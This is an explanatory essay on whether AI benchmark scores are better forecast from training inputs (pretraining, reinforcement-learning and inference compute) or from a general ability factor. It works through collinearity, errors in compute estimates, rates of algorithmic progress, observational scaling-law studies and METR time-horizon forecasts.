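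The developers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They didn't compare any axis with compute, and the axes don't divide the tests as the two-input account would. The second axis combines WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, with FrontierMath's very hard mathematics. The tests that best define the legacy axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so that axis may reflect when testers moved on to other benchmarks. The fluid-intelligence axis rests on abstract puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard, a difference that need not match any difference in how the models were trained. Epoch AI's second component doesn't match a type of compute either, since it mostly separates Claude models from OpenAI's.

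### When the inputs rise together

Relating test scores directly to training inputs avoids the problem of rotation, but the effects of pretraining and post-training are hard to separate because newer models have tended to have more of both. Suppose each generation gets ten times as much of both and scores 12 points higher on a reasoning test. The scores would be the same whether pretraining contributed all 12 points, post-training contributed all 12, or each contributed 6.

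Real inputs don't rise exactly in step, so a regression can estimate their separate effects, but imprecisely. If the logarithms of two inputs have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each effect (the typical size of its random error) is larger than it would be for unrelated inputs by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *r*²).

For *r* = 0.95, the standard error is multiplied by 1 / √0.0975, or about 3.2. Suppose the estimated effect of reinforcement learning is 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute. That effect would be clear with a standard error of 2 points, but hard to distinguish from zero with one of 6.4. Regaining the original precision would take about ten times as many models.

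Leaving out reinforcement learning would shrink the standard error, but the estimated effect of pretraining would then include gains that came from reinforcement learning. Leaving out release date would likewise attribute the effects of better methods to compute. But including the date makes the separate effects even harder to estimate, because both inputs have grown over time.

Adding models with the usual mix of training helps slowly. Finding models that differ in one input but not the other is much more useful. Models that share a base, such as GPT-4o and o1, differ only in later training and inference compute. Controlled experiments such as Shen and colleagues' chess runs can vary one input at a time, but only in small models and on a narrow subject.

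An unusual release such as GPT-4.5, which had a very large pretraining run but no reasoning training, can also help separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. But if the other ten models in a sample of eleven all had the two in exactly the same proportion, the separate estimates would depend entirely on GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had also trained it on better-chosen text, the regression would attribute the benefit to the amount of pretraining.

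### Errors in the compute figures

Researchers would mostly have to estimate post-training compute, and errors in their estimates would bias the results as well as making them less precise. Suppose models typically differ from the average by a factor of ten in reinforcement-learning compute, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. If reinforcement-learning compute has a correlation of 0.95 with pretraining compute, and the pretraining figures are exact, the estimated effect of reinforcement learning will be only about half the true effect. Nearly all of the other half will appear as an effect of pretraining. Pretraining could therefore seem to determine reasoning ability because researchers measured pretraining compute more accurately.

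Pretraining figures aren't exact either. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and that most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, adds that many used far fewer, according to 凤凰网. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, probably including Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5, which are among Anthropic's strongest models.

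Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would do little harm, because it shifts all the models by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. An error that grows over time or affects only one company matters more. If Claude's real compute rose tenfold over some period while outside estimates rose a hundredfold, the estimated gain from each tenfold increase would be half the true gain.

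Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, raises the question of whose compute to count. Training a student model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a teacher's worked solutions takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

Training the teacher model may have taken 10^25 operations. If researchers ignore that compute, a student distilled from it seems to have learned to reason with very little compute. If they add all of the teacher's compute to each student's total, they count the same operations many times. Developers often don't say which models they distilled, so researchers can't apply either rule consistently.

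### Sixfold or sixtyfold a year

Comparing models from different years also requires converting operations into effective compute, which depends on how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that rate by assuming that

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* its training compute and *b* the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Llama models, comparing models of different sizes that shared the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. They then used *k* to calculate *b* for leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

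e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to *k*, which comes from only 12 models. Using one Llama generation at a time gives annual factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper sets several ability levels on an index of ten benchmarks and tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each one. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the levels, and by nearly 60 a year in a weighted average.

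Ho and colleagues measure how methods improved among the most capable models, while MIRI measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability with fewer resources. Developers who are catching up know that the ability is possible and can train on the output of models that already have it. MIRI therefore includes distilled models, which Ho and colleagues exclude from their main estimate. But this difference may explain little of the gap between the two estimates, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

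MIRI also leaves out inference compute and most post-training compute, but uses each reasoning model's score at its highest setting. Gains from reinforcement learning and long answers therefore look like reductions in the pretraining compute needed. Its index also gives heavy weight to recent kinds of task that developers of older models had no reason to train for. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic adds that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and objects that the rates vary too much to be reliable, from about 2 times a year at one ability level to 30,000 at another. The author replies that the exact figure is uncertain but the rate is clearly higher than the older estimate of 3 times a year, and estimates 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

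One comparison in the post suggests that reasoning training doesn't explain all of the fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth as much training compute. It was clearly better with thinking switched on, but the two base models were also very close in ability. A tenfold reduction over that period is equivalent to about fortyfold a year. This is only one pair of models, and the author chose them partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

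*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, including one based on the falling price of using models. A single rate may not apply at every scale, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

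The choice of rate greatly affects an analysis of training inputs. If two models have the same raw compute but were released two years apart, the newer one has 36 times as much effective compute at a rate of sixfold a year, and 3,600 times as much at sixtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, the correction adds a multiple of the release date to raw compute. The larger the multiple, the harder it is to separate the effect of pretraining from everything else that changed over time.

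A single rate may also not fit every ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms, and better mathematical text doesn't necessarily help a model remember drug interactions. In Li's data, newer open-weight models of a given size did better on GPQA Diamond but hardly any better on recall. An analyst who multiplied every newer model's pretraining compute by six for each year would expect those models to have improved at recall too. Because they hardly did, a regression on the adjusted compute would underestimate how much pretraining contributes to knowledge.

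## Whether training inputs or a general factor forecast untested abilities better

A hospital choosing between two AI systems that haven't been tested on rare drug interactions could forecast their performance from a general factor, estimated from the scores each system already has. Or it could use an input-indexed model, which describes an AI system by what went into its training, such as parameters, tokens and operations. Developers hide many of those figures, and analysts disagree about how fast methods improve. An input-indexed model might still forecast better when two systems reach the same average score with different training inputs.

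### Three tests of a forecast

Researchers can test a forecasting model in three ways:

- In a left-out-benchmark test, they fit it to every benchmark but one and predict the scores on the missing one.
- In a later-model test, they fit it to AI models released before a certain date and predict the scores of those released afterwards.
- In a new-method test, they fit it to AI models trained in established ways and predict the scores of one trained in a way that none of the others were.

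If both developers used familiar methods, the hospital can treat rare drug interactions as a left-out benchmark. If either developer used a new method, the hospital's forecast also has to hold for models trained that way.

A forecast's success on left-out benchmarks and later models is weak evidence that it will work for new training methods, because almost any forecast succeeds while developers keep training in the same way. Suppose every developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Larger budgets then raise both inputs and every score. Pretraining compute, this year's average score and the release date would each predict next year's mathematics scores well, whether mathematics depended on pretraining or on reinforcement learning. Forecasters could tell which one mattered only if a developer changed the ratio between them.

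### A worked forecast with two inputs

Let *K* and *R* again be scores for knowledge and reasoning, measured in log-odds, and suppose a tenfold increase in each input has these effects:

| Tenfold increase in | *K* | *R* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

An existing model would score 50% on a new factual test, which nobody has run. On this test, log-odds rise one for one with *K*. A forecaster who knows only the average, and assumes the new test will follow it, predicts 60% after either increase. A forecaster who knows the inputs and these effects correctly predicts 62% after more pretraining and 50% after more reinforcement learning. The one-factor forecast is therefore 2 points too low after more pretraining and 10 points too high after more reinforcement learning.

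Now suppose a developer invents a kind of reinforcement learning that includes practice at recalling facts. Ten times as much of it raises *K* by 0.6 and *R* by 1.0. The model scores 65% on the test of facts. The input forecast still uses the old effects, so it predicts 50%, which is 15 points too low. The one-factor forecast uses the model's other scores, which have risen by 0.8 on average, and predicts 69%, which is 4 points too high. Scores reflect the effect of a new method even if nobody understands it, but they are available only after the developer has trained the model and someone has tested it.

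An input forecast can also fail because it leaves out an input. If earlier developers always raised both kinds of compute together, an analyst who recorded only pretraining would find that *R* rose by 1.1 with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That formula would fit perfectly until a developer kept pretraining fixed and used a thousand times as much reinforcement learning. It would then predict no change, but *R* would rise by 2.4, enough to take a score from 50% to 92%.

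### Scores against compute

In an early comparison of the two approaches, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. They took each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and reduced them to three principal components, *S*₁ to *S*₃, which captured about 97% of the variance. They then predicted results on a harder task with

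log-odds of the score = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃.

Ruan and colleagues fitted this equation to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used it to predict the results of the 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Other researchers had called these tasks "emergent" because small models fail at them and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. The three components predicted the results much more accurately than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted equations in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

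This result supports forecasting from scores, but not from a single general factor, because three components gave the best predictions in most of the experiments. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming. Compute still matters within a model family, where the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, so compute predicts ability poorly across a mix of families. The Phi models looked unusually efficient, probably because their developers had used other models to write training text and the count of training compute left out that computation.

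The study also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only weaker models. It could not compare that forecast with one based on compute, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a more direct comparison with 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted a benchmark from the first principal component of the other five, 10.2 points with pretraining compute, and 14.6 with release date.

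That comparison favours scores, because the forecaster has already seen how each later model did on five other tests. Pimpale and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison for the leading models, giving the forecaster only a model's compute or its release date. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from that input. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

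| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Arena rating | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Estimating a general factor first was useful even when nobody had tested the later model. Its advantage over forecasting directly from compute was only 1.4 points, though, and a handful of leading models is too few to establish a difference that small. Release date may have done better than compute because newer models also benefit from better methods. The compute figures left out post-training and inference, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that o1's way of using inference compute might invalidate their forecasts.

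Ho and colleagues tested their one-number index against a benchmark left out of it, the length of software task that models can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, against 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and 62% for the median benchmark. This is a good result for a general factor, but they split the models at random, not by date, so the test did not require predicting a new generation of models from an old one.

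### Skills that depend on parameters and text

A single total of operations is a crude description of training, and several studies have used more detail. *Sloth* gives each model a few skills and calculates each skill as

skill = *a* + *b*₁ log(parameters) + *b*₂ log(tokens) + *b*₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens).

All families share the same *b* terms, but each has its own *a*, which measures how efficiently the family turns parameters and tokens into that skill. The *a* term also reflects everything the formula leaves out, including text quality and any post-training. S-shaped curves then map the skills to scores on 12 benchmarks.

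The researchers tested the formula by giving it data from only the smallest model of a family and using it to predict the larger models' results. Its errors were competitive with those of the alternatives, including ones based on total operations, and were often lower. The smallest model is needed to estimate *a*. Without it, the forecaster must assume that the new family is as efficient as the others, which worked for some benchmarks but not all.

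*Sloth* would therefore have had difficulty forecasting the scores of the first reasoning models. It treats a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families, so it would have treated o1 as a new family too, with an unknown *a* for every skill. A forecaster could not have estimated those values from GPT-4o's parameter and token counts, and would have had to wait for scores from another model in o1's family, such as o1-mini.

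The formula can, however, forecast the results of repeated attempts, which are one use of inference compute. The researchers used seven smaller models to estimate how the chance of solving each problem in a mathematics test depends on the skills. They then predicted the skills of three larger models and used them to predict each model's chance of solving each problem. From these chances they calculated each model's average pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The predictions were close to the real results. Repeated attempts are simpler to forecast than long reasoning because they don't change the chance of success on each attempt.

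A stable forecast from training inputs also requires effects that don't depend on how the analyst sets up the model, and the evidence for this is less encouraging. In *Sloth*, reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the number of tokens. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all five people who wrote *Sloth*, analysed a larger version of the same data in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They estimated that mathematical skill rises by 0.77 with each unit of log tokens and by 0.43 with each unit of log parameters. For the skill behind BBH's puzzles, they estimated increases of 0.45 and 0.66, respectively.

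The two analyses conflict partly because *Sloth* groups MATH, BBH and MMLU under one reasoning skill, while the later framework separates mathematics from puzzles. The later result is consistent with the experiments in which relevant text prepared small models for mathematics better than extra parameters did. But the two analyses still have opposite implications for a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model or more text to improve mathematics.

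The structured capabilities model of Kearns also uses both inputs and scores. It has two layers:

ability = *w* × log(parameters) + the model's own deviation

log-odds of a score = a weighted sum of abilities + measurement error.

An ordinary factor model has no place for parameters, and a simple scaling law has no place for the deviations or the noise.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 of BBH's tasks. Size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The structured model fitted better than an ordinary factor model only on measures that penalise complexity. It did slightly worse on measures of how closely it reproduced the correlations between tasks.

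In an ordinary factor model with straight-line effects, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. The largest factor in the structured model accounted for 41%. This drop only weakly supports Kearns's view that the dominant factor stands in for model size, because a version with S-shaped curves and no information about size had factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, similar to those in the structured model. The curves therefore seem to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

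To test forecasting, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to relate those abilities to scores on the left-out task, and predicted the top 20%'s scores from that relationship. The average squared error, on a scale based on log-odds, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

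The large gap between size alone and the other two methods is convincing, though parameter count is about the simplest possible description of training inputs. The structured model's lead over principal components is unconvincing. About 70% of it came from one task, working out when somebody was free during a day. The structured model won on 12 of 19 tasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The test also can't separate knowledge from reasoning, because all the tasks come from BBH and none simply asks for facts.

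### Forecasting the tasks that agents can finish

Forecasts based on training inputs matter most for AI models that don't exist yet, such as the agents of 2030. METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates this horizon to compute in three steps.

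They first assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and so on both training compute and methods. Next, they assumed that methods improve according to how much compute a company spends on experiments. If training and experiments keep a constant share of the total, both drivers of the horizon then grow in proportion to research compute. Finally, they observed that horizons and compute had each grown at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025. Together these imply

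future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth),

with growth measured in logarithms. Horizons had doubled every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halved, they would double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share methods. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and text.

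The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes that compute for experiments is the main limit on better methods, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research themselves.

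The formula's compute variable is the total number of operations a company uses for research, so it doesn't capture changes in how the company divides them. By 2026 there were signs that such a change had mattered. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post about METR's updated estimates, horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold. Compute costs had not begun rising faster, so each doubling of compute came with about twice as many doublings of the horizon as before, a ratio the formula treats as constant.

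The post attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning. It predicts that horizon growth will return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up too much of developers' budgets for spending on it to keep multiplying. If so, total compute may again forecast horizons well, but from a higher level, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have.

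A formula with a separate term for reinforcement learning might have done better. If post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, then a term that made horizons about 1.5 times as long for each tenfold increase would account for the whole speed-up. That figure is easy to choose in hindsight, but at the start of 2024 nobody had published the data needed to estimate it.

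Even a yes-or-no fact about training, such as whether a model is a reasoning model, can improve a forecast. In Epoch AI's study of whether progress had accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures, although several curves that simply bent upwards did about as well on individual measures. Forecasters can't draw a line for reasoning models until there are several of them, so this approach helped them adapt quickly to the new method but couldn't predict its effect in advance.

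The speed-up may also be limited to what models can do when they write out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured horizons when models had to answer without doing so. Those horizons have doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. If that pace has been steady, a forecast made before reasoning models appeared would have stayed accurate for *U*, the score without written steps, but failed for *W*, the score with them. The two kinds of horizon were measured on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

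### The missing test

No published study seems to have used measured post-training compute as a predictor and tested whether its forecasts held once reasoning models arrived. The boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted to pretraining compute held for later models on most tests but not on mathematics. This shows where a forecast that omits post-training compute fails, but not whether including it would have corrected the forecast.

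Even with better records, the test might not work on past models. Before September 2024, most developers used so little reinforcement learning that its effect would have been very hard to estimate, and forecasting o1 would have meant extrapolating far beyond the data. A fairer test would use today's reasoning models, whose amounts of reinforcement learning vary much more. Researchers would fit the equations for *K* and *R* to those models, publish separate predictions for recall and mathematics, and check them after the next change in method. Only the developers have the compute figures this requires.

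### Inputs first, then a few scores

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between inputs and scores. Cai and colleagues use parameters and tokens for a first estimate, then correct it with the scores of the smaller models in the same family. The size of the correction depends on how much families usually differ and how noisy the scores are:

correction = surprise × *σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²).

Here the surprise is the gap between the family's early scores and the scores predicted from its inputs, *σ* is the typical difference between families, and *τ* is the typical error in measuring the surprise.

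Suppose the inputs predict that a large new model will score log-odds of 0.5, or 62%, on a test of facts. A smaller model in the family scored 0.8 higher in log-odds than its own inputs predicted. If *σ* is 1 and *τ* is 0.5, that gap gets a weight of 0.8, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The forecast for the large model rises to 1.14, or 76%. The forecast would stay at 62% if there were no early scores, and the correction would approach the full 0.8 as their number grew.

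Cai and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method, with four skills, to 285 models from 170 families. They withheld ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whose families had smaller models in the data, and calculated ranges that should contain 95% of the real scores. Nearly all the scores fell within these ranges. Very wide ranges would also achieve this, so the result is better evidence that the method estimates its uncertainty well than that its forecasts are precise. The study treats every fine-tuned version as a new family, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. As with *Sloth*, a new training method would count as a new family, and the forecast would depend on early scores.

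The forecast then depends on which early scores are available. The method assumes that a family that is unexpectedly good at one skill is probably good at others too, and Cai and colleagues estimate some of these correlations at above 0.5. Suppose the first reasoning model exceeds its forecast in mathematics by 2.0, and the correlation between mathematics and recall is 0.5. With the same *σ* and *τ*, the correction is 1.6 for mathematics and 0.8 for recall. The forecast for a test of facts would rise from 50% to 69% even if reinforcement learning had taught the model no facts and made it no better at recalling them. Here the correlation causes the same mistake as a general factor.

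A few scores on recall would prevent this. If the hospital wrote fifty questions about drug interactions and a model got about half of them right, the sampling error in the log-odds would be about 0.28. With *σ* at 1, the forecast would then move 93% of the way from the value predicted from the inputs to the value measured on the fifty questions. Fifty questions are far too few to show that a model is safe to use, but the hospital would learn more from them about the model's recall of drug interactions than from any number of mathematics scores.
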